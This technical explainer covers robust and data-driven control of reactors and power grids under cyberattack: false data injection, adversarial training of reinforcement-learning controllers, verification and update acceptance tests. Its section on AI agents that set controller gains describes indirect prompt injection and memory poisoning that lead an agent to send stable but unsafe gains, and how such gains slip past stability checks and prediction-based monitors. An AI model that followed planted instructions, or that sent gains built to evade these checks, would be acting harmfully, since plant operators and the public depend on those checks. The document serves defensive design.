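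For the reactor with u = kx, the Lyapunov condition is p − (a + k)²p > 0, where the number p takes the place of the matrix P. This is not yet linear, because the unknowns p and k multiply each other. Writing l for kp turns the condition into an LMI:

```
|   p      ap + l |
| ap + l     p    |   is positive definite
```

This holds exactly when p is larger than |ap + l|, which means a + k lies between −1 and 1. The entries change linearly with a, so a solution that works at a = 1.11 and a = 1.3 works for every value in between. With p = 1 and l = −1.2, the off-diagonal entries are −0.09 at one end and 0.1 at the other, so both matrices meet the condition. The gain is k = l/p = −1.2.

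With more states and inputs, the consistency set is no longer an interval with two endpoints to check. In *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020) write both the set and the Lyapunov condition as quadratic inequalities in the unknown plant matrices. A controller works for the whole set if every plant that satisfies the first inequality also satisfies the second. To test this, they extend the classical S-lemma. In outline, the implication holds exactly when subtracting some non-negative multiple of the first expression from the second leaves a positive result. This turns the problem into a single LMI, whose size does not grow with the number of records. Under a mild condition on the data, the test is exact, so if the LMI has no solution, no single pair of gain and Lyapunov function works for every plant in the set.

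Their smallest example shows that one controller can stabilize every plant in a large set. The true plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), but the designer knows neither the factor on x nor the factor on u. The data cover three recorded steps, and the squared disturbances add up to at most 1. A direct calculation puts the factor on x between about −0.16 and 3.16, and the factor on u between 0 and 2. Even so, u = −1.5x leaves a growth factor of at most 0.71 for every plant in the set. The limit of d below 1 does not apply to this set, because a plant with a large factor on x also responds strongly to commands. Two earlier design methods found no controller for the same data.

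Later work extends the approach to continuous-time plants. *Data-Driven Stabilization of Continuous-Time LTI Systems from Noisy Input-Output Data* (2025) uses only input and output data, while *Operator-based data embedding for data-driven control of continuous-time systems from noisy data* (2026) gives an exact LMI test for input and state data.

Requiring one Lyapunov function V for all the plants is stricter than requiring each plant to be stable, because stable plants could each have a different function. In return, the guarantee still holds if an attacker switches the system between plants in the set during operation, because V falls at every step whichever plant is active.

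### Limiting how much a disturbance grows

*H-infinity control* limits how far disturbances can push the plant, which stability alone does not. For a plant that starts on target, the H-infinity norm is the largest possible ratio of the square root of the summed squared deviations to the square root of the summed squared disturbances that cause them. The designer looks for a controller that keeps this norm below a chosen level γ. If each step multiplies the deviation by f, the norm is 1/(1 − |f|). For the reactor with u = −0.9x, f is 0.3 and the norm is about 1.43.

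If the learned factor may be wrong by up to d, the worst case over the set is 1/(1 − d):

| Largest error d | Worst amplification | Largest deviation caused by disturbances of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 (edge of the safe set) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 (outside the safe set) |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

For larger plants, van Waarde and colleagues give an LMI that finds one gain with a guaranteed γ for the whole consistency set.

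The same problem can be set up as a game. In *min-max design*, the defender chooses the controller whose worst outcome is the least bad, and an opponent chooses the disturbance to make the outcome as bad as possible. In *Robust and Resilient Control Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhu and Başar use a score that the opponent tries to raise and the defender tries to lower. The plant's deviations and control effort add to the score, and every unit of squared disturbance subtracts γ² from it. Below a certain γ, the opponent can raise the score without limit. If control effort is left out of the score, this threshold is 1 for the reactor. Each disturbance reaches the state before the controller can respond, so when γ is below 1, a larger disturbance adds more to the score than it subtracts.

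This game suits deliberate attacks better than a statistical noise model because it does not assume that the disturbance is random. A false command enters the reactor's equation in the same place as w, so the same amplification limit applies. But γ limits only a ratio, so the designer still needs a bound on the size of the attack to keep the plant in its safe set.

### An attacker who alters the commands

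Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven Control Against False Data Injection Attacks*, use a consistency set against an attacker who alters commands on their way to the actuators. They design the controller from a noise-free recording that determines the undisturbed plant exactly. The uncertainty comes from the attacker, who reads the current state, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the commands on any combination of channels. In the reactor, the attacker would add cx to the command, making the factor 1.2 + c.

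Liu and colleagues limit the size of the attack matrices, so every attacked version of the plant is within a distance δ of the real one. They also limit how often, on average, the attacker can switch from one matrix to another.

If δ is large, no fixed gain stabilizes all the attacked plants. In the reactor, this happens once c can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The controller therefore uses the latest measurement to narrow the set of possible plants. Suppose the reactor is at 0.1 when the attacker switches from no attack to c = 1.5. Still using the unattacked factor of 1.2, the controller sends −0.12, and the state rises to 0.15. The controller can then calculate the new factor, (0.15 + 0.12)/0.1 = 2.7. It sends −0.405, and the reactor returns to its target.

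In a larger plant, one measurement cannot determine every unknown number. At each step, the controller solves two semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems with LMIs as constraints. The first finds the smallest ellipsoid containing every plant that is within distance δ and fits the latest measurement. The second finds a gain that stabilises every plant in that ellipsoid.

This controller responds to each change of attack one step late, so the switching limit matters. If the attacker alternated between c = 0.6 and c = −0.6 at every step, a controller that cancels the last factor it observed would always cancel the wrong one, and deviations would grow by 20% per step. A fixed gain of 1.2 would shrink them by 40% per step. Adaptation helps against strong attacks that change slowly, but it can do worse than a fixed gain when attacks change quickly.

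Liu and colleagues prove that deviations die out exponentially if δ is small enough and the attacker switches rarely enough. An operator cannot calculate these limits from the recorded data alone, because they depend on the attacked plants.

Their simulations do not test this guarantee, because the attacks and faults exceed the bound δ that the controller assumes. The first simulation uses a two-state model of a power generator, a clean recording of 15 samples and two attack matrices. The controller assumes δ = 0.125, but the weaker attack shifts the plant by about 0.5 and the stronger one by 1.841, almost 15 times the bound. Liu and colleagues report that the controller kept the generator stable over 120 steps, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it. The second simulation, of an aircraft engine with faults instead of attacks, assumes a δ of 0.14, while the faults reach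 0.783. The controller also runs too slowly for the engine model, which needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. On a laptop, the two programs took 0.61 seconds per step, and a merged version took 0.22.

The attack model also excludes simple attacks such as adding a constant 0.2 to every command or holding the command at +1. It assumes that the false data are proportional to the state, so they vanish when the plant is on target.

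*Data-driven control of network systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later survey from largely the same group, extends the method to noisy data. Its set contains every plant the attack could create, but it may also include plants that no real attack could produce, and the controller has to be cautious about those too. Wang and colleagues write that nobody can calculate in general how much unnecessary caution this adds without knowing more about how the attacker behaves.

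### An attacker who hides in the noise

In *Data-Driven Robust Control Under Input-Output Stealthy Attacks*, Bhowmik, Bopardikar and Hespanha formulate DeePC as a game between an attacker and a defender. The stored recording is clean, but the attacker can falsify the recent measurements from which the controller forecasts (a deception attack) and alter the commands (an actuation attack). The defender chooses the weights on the pieces of the recording to minimise tracking error and control effort in the worst case.

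Unlike Liu and colleagues, they limit the attacker's strength only through the need to stay hidden. The defender knows only that the disturbances have a combined size of at most 0.01. The attacker knows the actual disturbance and can use whatever is left of that allowance. If the system's behavior no longer fits the bound, the defender detects the attack and wins the game, whatever damage the attack has done.

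Bhowmik and colleagues simulate a double integrator, which behaves like a cart on a frictionless track. The controller plans 15 steps ahead and tries to hold the cart at position 0.5. The actual disturbance is zero in one run and equals the full allowance of 0.01 in the other. They conclude that the attacker's influence shrinks as the actual disturbance approaches the allowance. The evidence is thin. The two runs also differ in the length of the recording and of the recent history, so the disturbance may not be the only cause of the difference. The paper also reports the results only as plots, with no measure of how much the robust plan helps.

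The theory gives sufficient conditions only for a local equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve with a small change, but a larger change might still help. It also covers only a single plan made in advance, although Bhowmik and colleagues expect it to extend to a controller that replans at every step.

Counting detection as a win for the defender is reasonable when the attacker wants to stay in the network for months. It fits the attackers in Poland poorly, because they openly reset equipment and stopped a turbine.

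### The price of a bound, and its edge

A larger bound enlarges the consistency set, and the controller performs worse because it must handle the extra plants. van Waarde and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated fighter aircraft with six states and 750 samples, using the square of the H2 cost from Anand's study. With perfect knowledge of the aircraft, the best possible cost is 1.000. The data-driven controller's cost was 1.007 at the lowest noise level, 1.146 with ten times the noise, and 3.579 with a hundred times. At twice that highest level, the design method produced no controller.

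In those runs the actual noise increased along with the bound, so they do not show how much an overly cautious bound alone raises the cost. Van Waarde and colleagues isolated this effect by returning to the case with a cost of 3.579 and tightening the bound by about a tenth. The noise still satisfied the tighter bound, and the cost fell by about a quarter, to 2.706. An overly cautious bound can therefore raise the cost considerably even when the plant is unchanged.

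A large bound can also prevent the method from finding a controller. Another simulation used 100 short recordings of a three-state plant at each of six noise levels. The method found a stabilising controller for all 100 recordings at the lowest noise level, but for only 73 at the highest.

These tests cover noise, not attacks. The mathematics is the same whoever caused the errors, but a bound on attacks needs different evidence. An engineer can estimate sensor noise by repeating a measurement, but past attacks are a much less reliable guide to the next one, because the attacker can choose to do something larger. A credible attack bound has to come from something the attacker cannot change, such as a mechanical stop that limits how far a valve opens, just as the engineer's range came from the reactor's chemistry. The bound also has to be the kind the theorem requires. A mechanical stop limits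 the absolute size of a false command, while Liu and colleagues need a limit on its size relative to the state.

If the bound is wrong, the design software may give no warning. The altered records made the reactor's factor look like 0.1. If the engineer allows for an error of 0.5, the consistency set runs from −0.4 to 0.6, which excludes the true factor of 1.2. The software still certifies the same faulty controller as before, u = −0.1x, with a worst growth factor of 0.5.

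Just beyond the bound, the system is unstable, but deviations can grow slowly. With u = −0.9x and a true factor of 1.95, they grow by 5% per step. Without disturbances, a reactor that starts with a deviation of 0.1 leaves the safe set at the forty-eighth step. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, a reactor that starts on target leaves it at the ninth. Someone may have time to intervene if they notice the deviation growing.

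Zhu and Başar combine robustness with resilience by modeling a generator that can jump from a normal mode to a post-attack mode and designing a controller for each. This approach covers attacks too large for a single consistency set, but only if the designer has foreseen the post-attack mode and the controller can detect which mode the generator is in.

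## Training neural-network controllers against an adversary

Linear design methods can prove that one controller works for every plant in a set, but many plants are too nonlinear or too large for these methods. For such plants, engineers can train a neural network by reinforcement learning (RL), as ENEOS and Yokogawa did for a distillation column. False readings can badly mislead a network trained only on true ones, so some researchers train the network against a simulated attacker. Controllers trained this way often do well in tests, but they have weaker guarantees than controllers designed with linear matrix inequalities.

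At each step of training, the policy observes the state and chooses an *action*, and the simulator returns the next state and a *reward*, the score for that step, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For the small reactor, the action is the command u, and the reward could be −x², which is highest on target. Training adjusts the policy to maximise its expected return:

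V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...]

Here s is the starting state; r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards; and E is the average over random events. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

### How a small error changes a command

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Suppose one unit adds up 100 readings, each with a weight of 0.1. Random errors of plus or minus 0.1 in the readings mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each error so that they all push the sum in the same direction, shifting it by 1. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit Goodfellow and colleagues with discovering this sensitivity and note that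 it is especially strong in networks with many inputs. This matters for grid controllers, which may read hundreds of voltages.

Policies that choose from a short list of actions are also vulnerable because a tiny change in a reading can change the action. For example, a reactor policy might do nothing while the reading is within 0.5 of target and otherwise apply the full command of 1 in the opposite direction. It sends 0 at a reading of 0.49 and −1 at 0.51. With true readings, it keeps a reactor that starts on target within 0.7 of target. If an attacker can shift each reading by up to e, the deviation can reach 0.7 + 1.2e, so the policy is safe only for e up to 0.25. The controller u = −0.9x, whose command changes gradually, stays safe for e up to about 0.67.

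### The attacker as part of the training problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, described this problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The plant moves according to its true state s, but the policy sees a false state ν(s), which the attacker picks from an allowed set B(s). For the reactor, B(x) could contain every reading within 0.1 of x. The training objective is then a min-max problem:

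maximise over policies π the minimum over attackers ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...]

where each action is π(ν(s)) and ν(s) lies in B(s). The H-infinity game for linear plants has the same structure, but there the opponent disturbs the plant itself. Here the attacker changes only what the controller sees.

If the policy is fixed, its value under the worst attack satisfies

V(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γV(s′)]

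where ŝ is the false state, the policy responds to ŝ, and s′ is the true state that follows. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right answer. For a plant with a few hundred possible states, a computer can do this exactly. For a grid with continuous voltages, it has to approximate.

Finding the best policy is harder. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues show that the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward under attack. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because it ignores the readings that the attacker falsifies. They also prove that in some problems no policy is best from every starting state, because improving protection in one state can weaken it in another.

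Their most practical result bounds the damage. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's choices on a true and a false reading. This distance is 0 if the policy gives every action the same probability in both cases and 1 if the two sets of possible actions do not overlap. The expected return then falls by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D

where R is the largest possible size of a reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large D to the training. On ten simulated tasks, from Atari games to continuous control, they report much better performance under strong attacks.

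The penalty seems to help more than the bound. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 × R × D, but no attack can lower the return by more than 200R, because the return always lies between −100R and 100R. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 1%. It also applies only to expected return, so it does not guarantee that a pressure stays below its limit. For example, a reactor policy that always sends zero has D = 0, and false readings do not lower its return, but a steady disturbance pushes the reactor out of its safe set in seven steps.

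### Adversarial training for voltage control

In adversarial training, an attacker falsifies readings while the policy is learning. The simplest version runs an ordinary RL algorithm on the attacked data. Zhang and colleagues found that this often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They cite an early attempt by Behzadan and Munir on the video game Pong, which is scored from −21 to +21, where the score under attack rose from −21 to only −5.

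Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, obtained better results on the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard simulated distribution grid. A bus is a node where lines, loads or generators connect. Their policy controls 20 solar inverters along with batteries, capacitor banks and voltage regulators, and acts once an hour for 24 hours. Its reward falls with voltage deviations, power losses and frequent switching. To keep training stable, they trained the policy without attacks for the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes, then attacked it with a probability of 0.5.

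The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 of the nominal voltage. Since voltages may range only from 0.95 to 1.05, a bus at the lower limit can appear to be at the upper one. Chung and Zhang used two attacks, both with full knowledge of the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes its false readings in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) refines them in 20. They tested each policy on 50 simulated days:

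| Attack in training | Reward, no attack | Reward under FGSM | Violations under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | −23.34 | 3,000 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 | −10.35 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 | −8.49 | 0 |

The policy trained against FGSM had no violations under that attack but 257 under PGD. Training against PGD protected against both attacks but increased wear, because the resulting policy operated about 40% more switches per hour under FGSM than under PGD.

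The first row also shows why average reward is a poor measure of safety. FGSM lowered the reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused almost twice as many voltage violations, so an operator who ranked attacks by reward alone would prepare for FGSM instead of PGD.

The policy in that row, which was not trained against attacks, is a weak baseline. It had 650 violations with no attacker and a lower reward than the other two policies, and Chung and Zhang call its slow learning surprising. A better-trained ordinary policy might have narrowed the gap. The tests also used only three load profiles and the same attack size as in training. They are good evidence that adversarial training can help on this network, but they don't prove that the adversarially trained policy would withstand a different attack, even one of the same size.

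### Constrained training

A policy can earn a high reward while breaking safety limits, if the gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. Constrained RL therefore keeps a separate account of violations and solves

maximise E[return] subject to E[total cost of violations] ≤ τ

The usual method for limiting safety violations subtracts λ × (cost − τ) from the return, where the cost measures violations and τ is the limit, and increases the weight λ while the policy exceeds τ. The limit applies to the average across runs, so if τ allows 0.01 violations per run, a pipe can still burst in one run out of 100. Setting τ to zero would rule out every violation, because a cost that is never negative averages zero only if it is always zero, but training reaches that limit only approximately.

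In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine this idea with an attacker who cuts the output of power stations. Their method has three levels. An optimiser first finds the cheapest way to run the grid. A simulated attacker then picks the generators whose loss would do the most damage, measured by cost, overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages. Finally, an RL policy controls large batteries to limit that damage. The policy receives the true state of the grid after the attack, so the method doesn't model attacks that falsify measurements.

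Early in training, the method replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It then uses a weighted average of the two, gradually shifting the weight to the policy's own action until the correction disappears. This average can still be unsafe, although Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues describe all of training as safe. For example, if the largest safe command is 0.6 and the policy outputs 1, the midpoint of 0.8 is unsafe. Unsafe actions matter little in a simulator, but they would matter when training on a live grid.

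They tested the method on the IEEE 30-bus and 57-bus grids, with up to four generators under attack. They report no violations in 500 test scenarios, although they also give the number as 5,000. The policy computes each response in 0.21 milliseconds, and its cost averages 5.2% above the optimiser's on the 30-bus grid and 2.04% above on the 57-bus grid.

The test conditions were favourable. The attacker could attack only generators that had a battery beside them, and each battery stored 1,000 MWh and was rated at 30 to 80 MW. A fully charged battery could supply its rated power for at least 12 hours, while grid batteries commonly last two to four hours. In the detailed example, the worst voltage reported under attack was 0.97, which is within limits, so the batteries had no voltage violation to correct at the buses shown. They did have to reduce the load on some lines, including one that carried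 about 252 MW at the peak of the attack.

The policy's speed may also be less of an advantage than it first appears. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues report that solving the battery problem directly has 817 times the computational burden of using the policy. If this figure refers to running time, the direct solution takes about 0.17 seconds, which could be fast enough for some grid emergencies.

The paper includes a proof that violations stay below any chosen tolerance if the penalties are large enough and training reaches a *stationary point*, where small changes to the network's weights no longer improve the training objective. Nothing shows that the 27.6 hours of training reached such a point. The proof also assumes that the policy is twice differentiable, but the network uses ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero. The evidence that the trained policy limits violations is therefore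 the test result.

### Training with a Lyapunov condition

Some methods aim to prove stability as well. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks*, consider an attacker who adds false signals to the commands. Their algorithm, a Lyapunov-based soft actor-critic, trains one network as the policy (the actor) and another to estimate the cost still to come (the critic). The critic also serves as a Lyapunov function L, which must satisfy

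E[L(k+1)] − E[L(k)] ≤ −βE[C(k)]

Here C is the squared distance between the plant and a well-controlled reference model, and β is a positive number. If the condition holds and L always lies between two positive multiples of C, the average squared deviation shrinks exponentially. Control theorists call this *stability in mean square*.

This proof holds only for a network that meets the condition. Training penalises violations on samples from the simulator, so it cannot show that the condition holds elsewhere. The condition also applies to the average change in L, so L may rise in some states if it falls enough in others.

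The policy designed by Wu and colleagues can keep the deviation small under a range of constant attacks, but it can meet the conditions of the theorem for at most one of them. Suppose an attacker adds 0.2 to every command in the reactor. The state can stay on target only if the policy sends −0.2 when x = 0. If the attacker subtracts 0.2 instead, the policy must send +0.2 for the same reading. It cannot do both because it receives only the current states of the plant and the reference model and has no memory.

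Wu and colleagues simulated a satellite and a single-link robot arm, neither of which is infrastructure. In the satellite tests, the attacker used constant, time-varying and state-dependent signals, and the learned policy held the satellite's attitude much better than a proportional-derivative (PD) controller did. A PD controller lacks the integral term that ordinary industrial controllers use to remove constant offsets, so the comparison under constant attacks favours the learned policy. Wu and colleagues trained ten policies and reported only the best, which was most effective against the state-dependent attack, possibly because its training had included a similar one. They warn that the method can fail in situations it was not trained on.

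### Verifying the finished network

After training, when the weights are fixed, a verification program tries to prove that no allowed combination of state, false reading and disturbance can take the plant out of its safe set. It can also check that a Lyapunov function decreases from every state outside a small band around the target, which training alone does not establish.

The small reactor shows what the program computes. Two ReLU units are enough to represent u = −0.9x:

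u = max(0, −0.9x) − max(0, 0.9x)

For x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.9, so u lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Adding the ranges of 1.2x, u and w puts the next state between −2.2 and 2.2. The controller is safe, but this calculation fails to prove it because it treats x and u as if they could vary independently.

Cutting the range of x into smaller pieces solves the problem:

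| State now | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.45 to 0 | −0.55 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.9 to −0.45 | −0.4 to 0.85 |

The two negative pieces mirror these. Every next state lies within the safe set, so the proof is complete. The same four pieces are also enough for the proof if an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.1, but the largest possible deviation rises to 0.94.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable's range is split into four, a plant with six variables needs 4,096 pieces, and a grid with 123 voltages needs about 10⁷⁴. Practical verifiers greatly reduce the work by dividing the range only where they must and tracking how each unit's output depends on the inputs. But the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

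Verifiers for image classifiers can handle networks with millions of weights, but they usually check only small changes to one image at a time. A proof for a controller must cover a whole region of states and include the plant's equations. The well-known stability proofs published up to 2024 mostly concern plants with a few state variables, such as pendulums and simplified drones.

None of the three attack-defence studies above verified its network. The satellite policy would be the easiest to verify, because it has 224 hidden units and its plant has six states. The policy for the 30-bus grid has 95 inputs and 512 hidden units, and the one for the 123-bus network has 2,048 hidden units. An operator who cannot verify such a network can still use a safety filter to check each command at runtime.

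### Attackers who adapt to the policy

Once an operator deploys a fixed policy, the attacker can study it and choose the most effective attack against it. The min-max objective covers this attacker in principle, but training approximates the minimum with the attack the designer programmed. The 257 violations in the voltage study show that a policy can fail when the real attack is more effective than the one used in training.

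In the tri-level method, the simulated attacker chooses which generators to attack before the batteries respond, without considering what they will do. An attacker who knew the battery policy might choose different generators, and the tests do not show how the grid would fare against such an attacker.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes training a policy and an attacker in turns. The designer freezes the policy and trains the attacker to minimise the policy's total return, then freezes the attacker and trains the policy, and repeats both steps. This prepares the policy for an attacker who plans ahead and may do no harm now in order to do more later. The method gives no guarantee against an attacker that the training failed to find. Since some problems have no best policy, the two sides may keep changing without settling.

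Testing gives a lower bound on the worst damage an attack can do, since a stronger attack than any the tester found may exist. Verification gives an upper bound, which holds if its model of the plant and the attacker is correct but may be far too pessimistic. When the two bounds are close, the operator knows roughly how much damage an attack within the assumed limits can do.

Keeping the network's weights secret makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Behzadan and Munir on attacks that carry over from one network to another, which an attacker can use without knowing the target's weights. Zhang and colleagues' theory does not cover attackers who can use everything they have seen so far to choose each false reading.

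### From the simulator to the grid

Learned grid controllers struggle even without an intelligent attacker. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built the *RL2Grid* benchmark with transmission operators and tested widely used RL algorithms on it. A policy must keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps, either by switching connections or by changing generator output. Its score is the share of the month that passes before the grid fails to meet demand or splits apart.

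| Simulated grid | Switching, RL alone | Switching, RL with operators' rules | Changing generation, RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 36 buses, maintenance and random line failures | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118 buses, planned maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 118 buses, maintenance, random line failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Each number is the best average score among the algorithms tested. On the larger grids, even the best policy kept the power on for only about six to nine days. Two simple rules helped most. Under the first, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The second adds to this by restoring the grid's original layout after an emergency.

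Constrained training also did poorly. On the 14-bus grid, a constrained policy failed to control the grid, kept exceeding its safety limits, and had even worse overloads than the unconstrained policies. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. This result makes the tri-level results harder to generalise, but it does not contradict them, because the tasks and algorithms differ.

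The 123-bus voltage study sets a much easier task than RL2Grid. Its policy makes 24 decisions a day on a distribution grid and is judged by how many voltages fall outside their limits. The RL2Grid policies make almost 9,000 decisions in a month, and one bad choice can end the run. Marchesini and colleagues capped computing at 48 hours and tested standard algorithms, so specialised methods could score higher on RL2Grid.

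A perfect score would also not be enough for operators, who must make sure that the grid survives the loss of any single component. The benchmark only disconnects lines at random. It uses synthetic data, and real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of buses. For future versions, Marchesini and colleagues suggest testing the failure of each single component or using an adversary tailored to the method under test.

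The difference between simulator and plant also weakens any protection against attacks. In the reactor, u = −0.9x keeps the state in the safe set if

|a − 0.9| + 0.9e + 0.1 ≤ 1

where a is the plant's true factor and e is the largest false shift in a reading. With a = 1.2, as in the simulator, the controller tolerates shifts of about 0.67. If the real factor is 1.5, it tolerates 0.33, and at 1.7 only 0.11. Model error and attack draw on the same safety margin, so a designer who spends all of it on the attacker has none left if the simulator is wrong.

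## Tampering with a deployed model or its settings

Once a controller is running, an attacker can compromise it by changing one gain or replacing a file of network weights, without having to mislead its designer. If an attacker changes the reactor's gain from 0.9 to 0.25, each step multiplies a deviation by 0.95 instead of 0.3. The loop is still stable, but old disturbances fade so slowly that their effects can add up to 0.1/0.05 = 2, compared with about 0.14 before. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, a reactor that starts on target leaves the safe set at the fourteenth step.

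### When an AI agent sets the gains

In *Stable but Unsafe*, Eslami and Yu (2026) analyse this problem for plants where an AI agent sends new settings to a conventional controller during operation. They call this route the *parameter channel*. It can carry gains, targets or the weights in a predictive controller's cost function, although their analysis covers only gains. They cite several research designs of this kind, including one for power grids.

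An attacker can replace a controller gain in transit or corrupt the AI agent that issues it. Agents read documents and keep notes, so the attacker can hide instructions in a document (*indirect prompt injection*) or plant false entries in the notes (*memory poisoning*). The agent then sends a harmful gain through the legitimate channel.

Monitors that compare measurements with predictions do not detect the change in gain. For the reactor, such a monitor predicts the next state as 1.2x + u, where u is the command the controller sent, so its error is just the disturbance w whether the gain is 0.9 or 0.25. A simple alarm on the state would do better. Deviations should never exceed 0.14, so an alarm set at that level would go off at the second step, when the deviation reaches 0.195, long before the reactor leaves the safe set.

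Eslami and Yu assume that both the agent and the controller check every new gain for stability. In a plant with several states, a gain passes if the *spectral radius*, the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the matrix that multiplies the state at each step, is below 1. They then ask how much harm an attacker can do with gains that pass.

One answer is a large temporary deviation, which requires at least two states. Suppose the reactor also has a cooling jacket whose temperature deviation z halves at every step. An attacker changes the controller to u = −0.7x + 5z, so that

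x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 5z(k)

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, well inside the stable range. But starting from x = 0.4 and z = 0.2, with no disturbance, x goes to 1.2, then 1.1, 0.8, 0.53 and so on towards zero. The reactor leaves the safe set at the first step. The original controller would have brought x down to 0.12.

Eslami and Yu measure this effect by the *transient gain*, the largest possible ratio of a later deviation to the initial one. They simulated a vehicle's sideways motion, yaw and roll, using a model with four states and a new gain every second. In a random search of 1,000 altered gains, they found one that raised the spectral radius only from 0.854 to 0.908 but raised the transient gain from 3.07 to 244.3. The peak came one second after the change.

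The example proves that a stability check is not enough, but 244 is a poor measure of the physical damage because it combines speeds, distances and angles in a single number that depends on the units, and because the linear model ignores the limits of the steering. The change to the gain was also almost as large as the original gain, so a limit on the size of each change could have blocked it. Eslami and Yu inserted the gains directly and simulated no AI agent, so their results do not show how easily an attacker could manipulate an agent into producing a particular gain matrix.

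A patient attacker can instead change the gain a little at a time. In the simulation, small changes in one direction made the loop unstable after 138 seconds. Eslami and Yu also use a classical bound on how far eigenvalues can move to derive a number of updates through which the loop is certain to stay stable. For the simulated loop, that number was only two, which is correct but too conservative to be of much use.

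They propose two checks, which they call preliminary and did not test. The first tracks the stability margin, 1 minus the spectral radius, and raises an alarm if it keeps shrinking. The second rejects any gain whose transient gain exceeds a limit. In the vehicle simulation, the harmful replacement lowered the margin only from 0.146 to 0.092, so the second check would have had to catch it. In the reactor, the first check would have to catch the change, because the margin drops from 0.7 to 0.05 while the transient gain is 1 for gains of both 0.9 and 0.25. Neither check uses the safe set or the size of the disturbances, so a plant also needs a direct test of safety.

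### Accepting or rejecting an update

The controller should establish who sent a new setting before testing it. The sender computes a *digital signature* from the file and a secret key, and the controller uses a matching public key to confirm that nobody has changed the file since. As Eslami and Yu point out, authentication defeats an attacker who replaces gains in transit, but not a corrupted agent, which would sign the harmful gain itself. The signature should cover the code, the limits and a version number as well as the weights or gains. Without a version number, an attacker could resend an old file with a valid signature.

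An AI agent should be able to propose a gain, but only a separate program should be able to write it to the controller. This program needs to reject both values outside a fixed range and changes that are too large. With only the second limit, an attacker restricted to changes of 0.05 per update could still move the gain from 0.9 to 0.25 in 13 updates.

The program then calculates what the proposed gain would do to the plant. For the reactor, the results look like this:

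| Proposed gain | Factor per step | Stable? | Largest deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.14 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.33 | Accept |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | Yes | 2 | Reject |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | No | No limit | Reject |

Gains between 0.2 and 2.2 are stable, but only gains of at least 0.3 keep the reactor in the safe set. Above a gain of 1, the command at the edge of the safe set would exceed what the actuator can deliver, and the calculation would not hold. The test therefore accepts gains from 0.3 to 1. For a larger linear plant, a computer can do the same calculation by adding up the largest effect each past disturbance can still have on each state. This sum includes temporary growth, so the test also rejects gains like the harmful one in the vehicle simulation.

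The test must cover every plant the engineer considers possible. If the reactor's factor could range from 1.11 to 1.3, as in the earlier consistency set, the lowest acceptable gain rises to 0.4. If the factor could range from 0 to 1.8, the only acceptable gain is 0.9, so letting an agent adjust the gain is pointless.

Targets also need a test. If an agent moves the reactor's target to 0.9 without changing the gain, the factor stays at 0.3 and any stability check passes, but disturbances can now push the state to 1.04.

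Even if each gain is stable when tested separately, switching quickly between two of them can make deviations grow in a plant with several states. Eslami and Yu avoid this by assuming that the agent waits long enough between updates. A stricter acceptance test could instead prevent it by requiring every gain to make the same Lyapunov function fall, as in the robust designs above. Under this test, deviations could temporarily grow by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the longest to the shortest axis of the function's elliptical cross-section.

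The agent must not be able to change the program that runs the test, its model of the plant or its limits, or an attacker who controls the agent could change them too. The plant model must also stay accurate. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey mainly of robots and vehicles, that validating once is not enough because the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. One calculation covers every state of a linear plant, but a nonlinear plant needs a test for each operating range, and another when the equipment changes.

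### Controllers that differ only under attack

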